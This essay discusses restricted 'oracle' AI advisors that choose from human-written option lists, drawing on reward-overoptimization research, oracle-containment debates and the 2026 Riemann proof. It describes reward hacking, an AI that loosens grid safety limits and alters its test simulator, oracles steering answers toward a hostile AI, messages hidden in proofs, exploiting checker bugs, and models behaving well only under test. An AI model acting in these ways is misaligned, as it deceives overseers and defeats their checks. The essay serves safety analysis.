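*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements, made at OpenAI with models from the GPT-3 family. Human judgements are expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its scores "gold". This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which the researchers used to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers by proxy score and checked their gold scores.

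The gold score rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n it followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the divergence, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Larger proxies and more training data gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a proxy learned almost nothing.

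For example, if the peak is at d = 2, the best number of answers is about 147. Three answers give 55% of the gain available at the peak, and the gain doesn't vanish until there are about 24 million answers. On a curve like this, a restricted question with three options is well below the dangerous range, as are most lists that people could write by hand.

Later work shows that not every proxy behaves this way. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, argue that as n grows, the true value either moves steadily in one direction or changes direction exactly once. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a more cautious theorem that is probably safer to rely on. It says the true value changes direction at most as many times as the underlying relation between score and true value does.

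Gui and colleagues also explain why a proxy that looks good on average can fail. With 64 answers, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores nearly half the time, so the result depends largely on how the proxy behaves there. If the proxy's errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated to the true value, more answers always help. If large errors are somewhat more common than in a bell curve, the gains may only level off, but if extreme errors are common enough, the winner's true value eventually falls back to that of a random answer. It can fall even lower if the errors are largest for the worst answers, as with the new chemical in the malaria example. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) adds that selection can keep working when some scores are very large, as long as most of those scores come from correct answers.

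Such failures were uncommon in real data. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, with 32 answers to each question. In six combinations, all involving writing code, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average. With one reward model, accuracy peaked when choosing between two answers, and with three others, any selection lowered accuracy. One of those three had 340 billion parameters, so large reward models can fail this way too.

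The result depends on the reward model as well as the task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Gui and colleagues found no clear decline in accuracy with the reward models they tested, but *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy rose and then fell. Adding a "caution" penalty for unusual answers removed the decline.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment of Gao and colleagues with newer models, up to 300,000 comparisons and a gold model of 70 billion parameters. The best achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theory, the useful amount of selection also depends on that logarithm, so stronger selection is worthwhile only if more information has gone into the scores. The health agency can draw a similar lesson and use a utility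 function written in an afternoon only to choose from a short list of options. But the gain grows slowly as information is added. If the square-root rule held exactly, doubling the gain available from 100 comparisons would take 100 million.

Robots are the closest parallel to the agency's problem because they have to balance a task against safety. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot propose up to 75 movements at a time, and a program predicted the results and picked one. With accurate predictions, going from one proposal to 75 raised the share of tasks the robot completed safely from 43.8% to 49.8%. With deliberately faulty predictions, it rose only to 47.0%. On one group of tasks near people, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 proposals to 70% with 75.

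### Fixed goals and learned values

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) presents a formal argument that nobody should give a powerful AI a fixed goal. It considers an AI that knows its environment well and searches every available plan for the one whose outcome scores highest. Under the paper's assumptions, the result is catastrophic unless the scores contain an impractically large amount of information about what people want. The designer has to identify a vast number of good outcomes, because any one of them may turn out to be unattainable.

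In one example, an AI maintains software for a power grid and is rewarded for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes.

The proof assumes that when the AI learns the value of one outcome, it learns nothing about the others, or nothing about those outside a cluster of similar outcomes. Real preferences are much more regular. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimisation can make even a poor objective useful, which supports restricting the question. For example, if the grid's operators listed three options for the AI to compare, they would never include "alter the simulator".

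The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell propose making the machine uncertain about its goal. In their "assistance game", a person and a machine both receive the payoff the person cares about, but only the person knows what it is. The machine therefore has a reason to watch the person, ask questions and accept correction.

The off-switch game shows how uncertainty about what a person wants can give a machine a reason to defer to them. Suppose a machine estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 1,000 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −1,000. Acting immediately is worth 200 on average, and switching itself off is worth nothing. If it proposes the plan and the person vetoes it whenever it is harmful, the average is 600, so the machine does best by leaving the decision to the person. A machine certain that the plan was worth 1,000 would gain nothing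 by asking. In the malaria example, an advisor uncertain about the utility function might ask whether the agency really meant to ignore everything after year five.

The advantage depends on the person's judgement. If the person wrongly approves or vetoes 40% of plans, asking is worth only 200, no better than acting alone. Ryan Carey also points out that a machine with mistaken assumptions about people can lose its reason to obey the off switch. A restricted advisor doesn't need such a reason, because it can't act even if the agency rejects its answer.

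Value learning has a deeper difficulty, which Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann described in 2018. People's behaviour depends on both what they want and how well they pursue it, and behaviour alone can't separate the two. If the agency funds nets every year, it may want to save lives and be right about nets, want to save lives and be wrong about them, or just like nets. The record would also fit an agency that wanted more deaths and always chose badly. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this. The machine needs assumptions about how people make mistakes, and it can't get them from the behaviour itself.

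Defenders of value learning can reply that people make such assumptions about one another all the time, usually successfully, and that people can tell a machine what they want as well as show it. A written utility function is one way of telling it. In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that a machine treat a stated reward as evidence about what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. The machine would be careful in situations the designer had probably never considered. Such an advisor would treat "deaths over five years" as a good guide to choosing between nets and ordinary spraying, but a poor guide to judging an untried chemical.

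Developers can also describe values in prose. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026 and used in their training, mostly explains the reasons for the behavior it describes, but sets firm rules for some of the highest-stakes cases. Unlike an advisor limited to naming options, a model with values like these could object that a utility function stops at year five. But the constitution generally ranks not undermining human oversight above the model's other values, because training may have left those values flawed.

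For a short list of familiar options, a fixed utility function seems better than learned values because it is easier to inspect than a trained model's values. If the function covers only five years, for example, anyone can see that and ask about year six. Learned values are more helpful with effects that nobody thought to write down.

### Revising the function between questions

The agency can also correct its function as it goes. Suppose the list includes every number of rounds up to ten, and someone finds the advisor's choice of ten excessive. The agency then extends its count of deaths to ten years, which captures half of the later deaths. The advisor now chooses seven rounds, which averts 1,260 deaths overall, while the best plan, five rounds, would avert 1,500. The half-correct revision recovers most of the loss because the harm grows gradually. The same revision would not help with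 a chemical whose victims all die after year ten.

Revising the utility function works best when the flaw shows up early. In this case, the first clear evidence may arrive after year five, when the agency has finished spraying, so someone has to know about resistance beforehand. The agency also has to reconsider the options it rejected under the old function, since one of them might rank highest under the new one.

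Experience with reward models is moderately encouraging. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes evidence that retraining a reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the last. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can fix any failure they find, but doubt that anyone can list all possible failures in advance. They instead suggest having the AI ask its designer about outcomes it is unsure of. An advisor that only names options can't ask, so the agency has to find the doubtful cases itself.

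### Asking under several utility functions

The agency could give the advisor the same list several times, with a different function each time. For the options in the spraying table, the advisor picks ten rounds under the five-year count and six under the ten-year count. The difference shows that the answer depends on what happens after year five. The agency can learn this even if nobody there has heard of resistance, as long as someone suspects that the time limit matters.

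Agreement is less informative. The agency might write separate functions for deaths, illness, hospital admissions and missed school days, and get ten rounds as the answer every time because all four leave out everything after year five. Developers have had the same trouble with groups of reward models. Aouad and colleagues note that combining several models can reduce over-optimisation, but Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in a 2023 paper that it doesn't eliminate the problem, because the models often share errors.

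When the answers differ, the agency still has to decide which function is closer to what it wants, a question about values that the advisor can't answer. It could avoid deciding by asking for a ranking and drawing lots among the top few options. This takes little effort, but it only reduces the effect of a flaw in the function. Khattar and colleagues tried something similar with 75 proposed movements, choosing at random but favouring high scores. For one type of prediction error, this raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2% and cut the share of attempts with a safety violation from 9.5% to 7.2%. The improvement was smaller for another type, and the best amount of randomness varied.

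### Asking separately about side effects

The agency can ask a separate question about side effects to remove bad options before the main choice. For example, it can ask "Which of these programmes would cause the most insecticide resistance by year ten?", which is a valid restricted question, and rule out the programme the advisor names. Anyone who knows enough to ask this could have included resistance in the utility function, but the separate question is easier to write because the agency doesn't have to decide how many deaths a given amount of resistance is worth.

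Screening lets the agency compare more options safely, up to a point. In the example where one programme in a hundred uses the disastrous chemical, suppose the agency's questions catch nine in ten of those programmes. The best length for the list then rises from about three to about 20, and the average number of deaths averted overall rises from 1,570 to 1,960. With 201 programmes, there is still an 18% chance that one using the chemical passes the screening and is chosen.

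Khattar and colleagues saw the same limit in their robot. They screened out every movement that the program predicted would be unsafe and chose the best of the rest. Unsafe movements got through in 95 decisions when there were five proposals and in 161 when there were 75, because the longer list contained more unsafe movements that looked safe and scored well. A perfect advisor wouldn't make the bad predictions that caused this, but a question that defines the side effect badly would let harmful options through in the same way.

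The agency could try to catch effects it hasn't thought of by asking which programme would change the most official statistics by more than 10%. This needs no judgement about which changes matter, and it might expose a programme that empties rural clinics or poisons fish. It would miss anything that nobody measures, and it would also flag good changes, so somebody would have to go through the changes and decide which were bad.

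The most useful question would be "What have we overlooked?", but it isn't one of the bounded questions the advisor may be asked. The agency can ask a different AI and treat its replies only as suggestions. If that AI warns that mosquitoes might become resistant, an entomologist can check the warning, and the agency can then ask the restricted advisor which programme would make resistance worst. If neither the other AI nor anyone at the agency raises resistance, the advisor will still truthfully recommend ten rounds.

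## What the restriction costs in usefulness

A restricted advisor can't warn the health agency about resistance unless somebody asks, and it can't suggest a programme that nobody has listed. In a dialogue Yudkowsky wrote about losses of this kind, Alice proposes safer and safer question-answering AIs, and Bob, who seems to speak for Yudkowsky, objects to each. They end up with a design that Bob thinks might be safe, but he can't see what anyone would use it for.

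### From an open answer to a single proof

Bob wants an AI that can protect the world from other superintelligent AIs, and he thinks a genie that could build its own nanotechnology might do this. If an oracle were only 0.01% safer than a genie, he would choose the genie.

Suppose a genie has a 10% chance of being safe, and a safe genie has a 90% chance of protecting the world, so it succeeds 9% of the time. Suppose also that an oracle has a 30% chance of being safe, but a safe oracle has only a 20% chance of protecting the world, so it succeeds 6% of the time. Bob's preference for the genie makes sense if somebody else will soon build a dangerous AI, because a safe oracle that isn't useful enough would then only postpone the disaster. If no such AI is coming soon, the failures matter more, and an unsafe genie would probably do more damage than an unsafe oracle.

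Alice seals her oracle in a chamber on the Moon with one radio link. Bob worries that it could manipulate the people who read its messages, so she limits each answer to a few bits and fixes when it replies. When Bob asks what use a few bits would be, she suggests asking which of two policies is better for getting the world out of danger from AI. This is almost a restricted question, but it still needs a utility function to define "better".

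Bob replies that a hostile AI could coordinate with future AIs, so any answer might steer the world towards them. This objection has more force here than for malaria programmes, because nobody can vet a policy on advanced AI as thoroughly as a plan to hand out bed nets. Suppose each of two policies has an independent 30% chance of ending in disaster, and people can't tell which is worse. If they toss a coin, the risk is 30%. If the advisor can tell, a friendly one lowers the risk to 9%, since both policies would have to be bad, and a hostile one raises it to 51%. The advice is better than the coin if the advisor is more likely to be friendly than hostile, but the short list gives very little protection.

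Alice's last offer is an AI that only proves theorems. People choose a theorem in advance, and the AI looks for a proof from the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms, the standard foundation of mathematics. Like the filter Christiano imagined, a simple program reports only whether the proof is valid, printing 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. Thermite then destroys the program, so nobody reads the proof.

Bob agrees that this might work. If the checker is sound, people can trust a 1 even from a hostile AI. They can conclude much less from a 0, because the theorem may be false, or the AI may have failed to find a proof or withheld one. A hostile AI could therefore slow people down, but it couldn't get them to believe a false theorem. They can't check the answer "medicine" this way, because no program can verify that the medicine would save more lives than nets.

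Bob complains that the design is useless. He says researchers at MIRI hardly ever know exactly which theorem they want to prove, and when they do, they settle it within about a week. Most of their work is thinking up the theorems. He says Alice's box would put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but theirs only a week or a month ahead. Alice then suggests letting the AI propose theorems too, and Bob answers that this would give it a rich channel for influencing how people design future AIs.

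### The Riemann hypothesis

Alice's example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Bob asked how settling it would save the world. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

The checking resembled Alice's design. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers confirmed the proof within about a day. The statement came from Mathlib, a large shared Lean library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it. Two tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Several independent programs then checked an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have affected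 them.

Alice assumes that an AI can't fool the checker. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, including bugs in Lean's own checker and several other checkers. Some people worried that an AI asked for a proof might exploit a bug instead of doing the work, though Breitner has not seen one try this without being told to. He wrote a new checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, and the volunteers used it on Alpöge's code.

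People can now trust an enormously long answer that none of them has read, but how much they gain depends on what they wanted. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should give people insight, which this one has not yet done. Alice's oracle would leave mathematicians with even less, because it would also destroy the proof's 17 million lines. But insight matters less to people who only need to know whether a result is true, and that is mostly what a health agency needs when choosing a programme.

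The proof also took months of guidance from Alpöge, as Marcus (2026) stresses in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*. In his announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he steered towards a promising situation and that Claude then far outpaced him. Claude's most surprising suggestion was to chain an operation called a theta lift about √X times when studying the primes up to X, which means about a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million. Someone writing a list of three options would be very unlikely to include that one.

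Other computer-checked results came closer to the oracle's conditions. In August 2026 Anthropic had Claude write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. Claude took eleven days, and people wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem. The Brief (2026) summarises work in which an AI system settled nine open problems of Paul Erdős and 44 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences, for hundreds of dollars each. Mathematics suits this approach unusually well because mathematicians have spent decades collecting precise, unproved statements.

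Safety research has few such statements. *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* offers twenty uses related to alignment, including an encryption scheme that no future AI can break and a chatbot that is provably "helpful, harmless and honest". Readers replied that someone would first have to define "honest" in formal logic, and that this was the hard part. Even the list's author thought only two or three of the uses were practical with systems built before AI far surpasses humans.

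Bob therefore seems to have been right about where the oracle would help, though he understated how much. The guarantee on Breitner's checker is a theorem that people knew they wanted, and it protects them from an AI that cheats. Engineers can state many properties like this, such as software never leaking a password, long before they can prove them.

Yudkowsky took the Riemann proof as a warning. In a reaction that Mowshowitz quotes, he expects the proof's methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Malaria programmes are hard to test in this sense, so progress in mathematics may help an advisor much less when it has to compare three of them.

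### Who thinks of the options

The biggest drawback of a restricted question is that someone other than the AI has to think of the possible answers. How much this matters depends on the task.

| Task | Where the options come from | What the advisor adds |
|---|---|---|
| Funding research | Applicants send in proposals | A forecast of which will succeed |
| Choosing drugs for trials | Chemists already have candidates | A forecast of which will work |
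| Setting flood policy | Officials can draft several plans | A forecast of the damage under each |
| Finding a bug in a program | A computer can list every line | The line to inspect |
| Inventing a vaccine | Nobody has them yet | Very little |

In the first three tasks, people have more ideas than they can try, so an advisor that judges ideas well is very useful. It is less useful when the best option hasn't been designed yet. If nobody has designed a vaccine that could avert 20,000 deaths, a perfect advisor comparing nets, spraying and medicine will still choose medicine, which would avert 3,000.

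Instead of asking the advisor to invent something, the agency can sometimes ask it which inventors to fund. Suppose three laboratories have a 5%, a 10% and a 20% chance of producing that vaccine, and the agency can't tell them apart. On average, funding one at random averts about 2,330 deaths, while funding the one that an accurate advisor names averts 4,000, which is more than the medicine averts. People still have to invent the vaccine, and if none of the three laboratories has the right idea, the advisor can't supply it.

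An AI that is free to go beyond the question can be more useful. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it found a different new result along the way and offered to write it up as a paper. In the same position, Alice's oracle would have printed 0 without reporting the new result.

*Tools want to become agents* gives a reason to be careful about letting the AI write the options too, even if it has no aims of its own. The best plan for reaching a goal uses the available resources as effectively as possible, and the AI is one of the most powerful of those resources. An AI asked for the best malaria plan might therefore propose that the agency let the AI run the programme, an option that people writing their own list could leave out.

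### What people proposed to ask

In 2012 the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, asked LessWrong readers for questions that would be safe to put to an oracle, in a post titled *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?* A few replies suggested open requests for plans, such as how to write a Friendly AI or how to start a very profitable business without revealing that its owners have an oracle. Much of the discussion was about what counts as an oracle, how to limit its resources and whether it could be safe at all. One reader wanted to limit the oracle to 100 kilowatt-hours per question, and someone replied that this is enough energy to create a new entity that would do the work and bring back the answer.

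Readers' more cautious suggestions were to ask only for answers that people could verify, to demand proofs that a machine could check, and to mix in questions with known answers so that the oracle couldn't tell a test from a real request. One reader doubted the whole exercise, because one AI that doesn't destroy the world doesn't stop somebody else's AI from doing so. The reader asked why questions that "only save a few million lives" would even matter.

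Bob uses the same standard when he calls the proof oracle useless, and by that standard an excellent malaria advisor would be useless too. It seems a poor standard for deciding whether to build an advisor. One that saves a few million lives can be worth building even if it doesn't reduce the danger from other AIs.

Armstrong's *Contest* (2019) offered $1,000 for questions that were both safe and useful. The best question for a counterfactual oracle, which earns its reward only when nobody sees its answer, would win $350. Another $350 was for the best question for a low-bandwidth oracle, which picks its answer from a list, and the remaining $300 was for other good ideas. Armstrong's own example was a funder with a million possible AI safety projects, which are easy to list but hard to judge.

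Wei Dai's entry, "Consequentialist", was the most like a restricted question. People write a list of actions, the oracle picks the one with the best consequences, people carry it out, and judges later decide how much to reward the oracle. Wei Dai said this more or less covered all his other ideas for a low-bandwidth oracle. Unlike the 2012 proposal, it leaves the goal to the judges' opinions, so nobody has to write a utility function. But this also gives the oracle a reason to favour actions that will impress the judges.

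A reader called cousin_it found a worse problem. Suppose a hostile AI is about to appear, and one action on the list would stop it. If the hostile AI would give the oracle the highest possible reward, the oracle gets the most reward by recommending a different action. The oracle could do this without a goal of its own, as long as someone could seize control of its reward before the episode ends.

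In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, Armstrong (2020) gave the low-bandwidth prize jointly to two other ideas. In Wei Dai's "Pre-Crime 2", the oracle names a place to look for evidence of the most serious crime that anyone is planning or committing, and investigators search there. William_S proposed "Plan Criticism", in which people with a plan for an aligned AI list possible lines of criticism. The oracle picks one, and people choose another at random and, after thinking about both for some time, judge which was more useful.

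In both ideas the oracle tells people where to look, and they judge what they find. "Bug Finder", another of Wei Dai's entries, does the same with lines of code. This gets around the shortage of options because a computer can generate an enormous list. If Pre-Crime 2 divided the Earth's surface into one-metre squares with ten places to look in each, it would have about 5 × 10¹⁵ possible answers, or 52 bits. A limit on the risk that depends on the length of the list would be useless here. The protection is that people use the answer only to choose one place to inspect. At worst, a false answer about a bug wastes some time and leaves a real bug in the program. The harm can be greater with Pre-Crime 2, which could send the police into an innocent person's basement, and Wei Dai described the scheme as a "minimally intrusive police state".

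The $350 for counterfactual oracles also went to Wei Dai, for several ideas in which the oracle predicts what people would have produced if they had done some difficult work. One was to predict the best future posts on a forum for alignment research. Armstrong gave cousin_it $150 for showing that if oracles make predictions over overlapping periods, a hostile AI in the distant future could pass a message back from one prediction to the next until it reached the present. An answer chosen from a short list leaves much less room for such a message.

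Another entrant suggested having an oracle solve mathematical problems and selling the solutions. Armstrong replied that he could easily hide messages in valid proofs by adding unnecessary steps, which is a good reason for Alice's thermite. The Riemann proof gives a sense of how much text a proof could hide. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge made it long partly as a joke and expects most of it to prove unnecessary. If a hostile author had one free yes-or-no choice in every hundred lines, its 17 million lines could hold 170,000 bits, or about 21,000 letters of ordinary text. One reader suggested asking for the shortest possible proof, which would remove most of those choices.

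### Forecasting the effects of a choice

A restricted advisor is only as useful as its forecasts, and most tests of AI forecasting ask about events that don't depend on what the forecaster's client does. In late 2024 Metaculus, a forecasting site, ran a tournament in which 44 bots answered 402 questions. Ten professional forecasters answered 122 of the same questions and did better than the best bot, but the gap could have been luck (p = 0.079). Models have improved a great deal since, but a good record on elections and share prices doesn't establish that a model can predict what would happen under each of three malaria programmes.

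Experiments give better evidence, because researchers can see what happened under each treatment. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 survey experiments on Americans. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. Accuracy stayed high for unpublished studies, which the model could not have seen in training. The experiments mostly measured short-term effects on survey answers, which are much easier to predict than deaths over five years.

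In 2025, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested a question closer to the restricted kind. They gave models descriptions of two AI research ideas and asked which would do better on a stated set of benchmarks. A system they had trained on past results was right 77% of the time, while leading general models did no better than guessing. On a smaller set of ideas about language processing, the trained system scored 64%, compared with 49% for human experts.

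Even 77% accuracy would be valuable to a laboratory with more ideas than money. Suppose it has eight ideas, and the advisor compares them in pairs, with the winners advancing to the next round. The best idea has to win three comparisons. If the advisor's errors are independent, this happens 0.77³ = 46% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random draw. The general models' failure suggests that an advisor may need training on many past choices of the same kind. AI research supplies thousands of these, but a health agency might have only a few dozen.

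Unprecedented events are even harder to forecast. Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast in which Claude gave a 0.05% chance that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved within 40 days and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Shortly afterward, Alpöge announced a proof. Human forecasters also did poorly, typically estimating that a proof would come in 2035. Alice's question about two policies for surviving advanced AI depends on many such events, so even an honest answer might be of little use.

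### Competition from agents

An organisation that writes lists and waits for an AI's answers may lose to one that lets an AI act. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* made this argument in 2016 using Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even an infinitely fast computer can only double the system's speed, so the temptation to remove the person grows as the computer improves.

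The essay also describes "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves that several programs suggested, much as an asker would with a reversed restricted question. By about 2007, the mistakes people added increasingly decided the games.

AI agents can now take on far longer tasks than in 2016. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that public models succeed about half the time on tasks that have checkable answers and take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. If a programmer makes a significant choice every ten minutes, a 27-hour task involves 162 choices. If somebody had to spend five minutes writing options for each, the lists alone would take 13.5 hours, half as long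 as doing the job by hand. Few people will develop ordinary software that way when an agent is available.

Developers have little reason to resist building agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that AI companies build agents because users want them and doing so makes business sense.

Agents may also learn faster than a restricted advisor because they can choose their own data, while the advisor learns only from what its askers decide to try. A medical trial that adapts to its early results has a similar advantage and can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial would need.

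These arguments are strong for trading, chess and software, where decisions are frequent and delays worsen the results, but weak for a malaria programme. If the agency spends a month writing options and consulting its advisor, and the programme then runs for five years, an agent that made the same decision instantly would shorten the whole process by less than 2%. Dams, drug trials and new laws also take much longer to carry out than to decide on, and people will often insist on a public discussion anyway.

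Byrnes made a broader case for oracles in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*, though he later changed his mind about much of it. He argued that every safe kind of AI will face competition from something less safe and more powerful, so people will have to agree to stop somewhere, and oracles are a sensible place to stop. A rule that the most capable AIs may only put pixels on a screen is simple, and outside auditors might be able to verify that it is followed. By comparison, nobody knows where to draw the line for an agent with a low enough impact.

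A rule for restricted advisors could be even easier to audit. The asker would register each list of possible answers before asking, and an auditor would confirm that the AI's only output was an item on it. But readers of Byrnes's post doubted that requiring a person's approval would make much difference once that person approved everything, and an auditor can't easily tell whether someone thought about a decision before approving it. The readers also expected companies to argue that each profitable upgrade was still permitted.

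### Helping to make later AI safe

Like Bostrom and Armstrong, Byrnes thought an oracle could advise people on designing a safe agent. He added that an oracle too weak for that could help them build a better oracle. If a restricted advisor could do the same, its slowness would matter less, because people would need it only until they had something better. Bob would answer that the hard part of alignment is thinking of the right idea, which a restricted question leaves to people.

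That was a fair description of MIRI's mathematics. Much of today's alignment research is more like drug development, with many candidate methods and not enough time or computing power to test them all. Developers could list three training methods and ask the advisor which would produce the model that sabotages the fewest tasks in a specified set of tests six months later. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that AIs can learn to answer such questions. The developers can also measure how the chosen method turned out.

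Developers choosing a training method could not ask the advisor which one is safest. They would have to use test results as a proxy for safety, and a long enough list of methods might include one that produces models which behave well only when they notice a test. An advisor's own preferences would also do the most harm in a comparison like this, because the answer helps decide what its successors will be like.

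Questions about flaws avoid some of this difficulty. Developers could ask which line of their next model's containment software has the most serious bug, or which of twenty criticisms of their safety plan most deserves a week's work. If the advisor points to a real bug, they can confirm and fix it without trusting the advisor. If it points to a harmless line, they have lost some time, and the answer, like Alice's 0, is no evidence that the software is secure.
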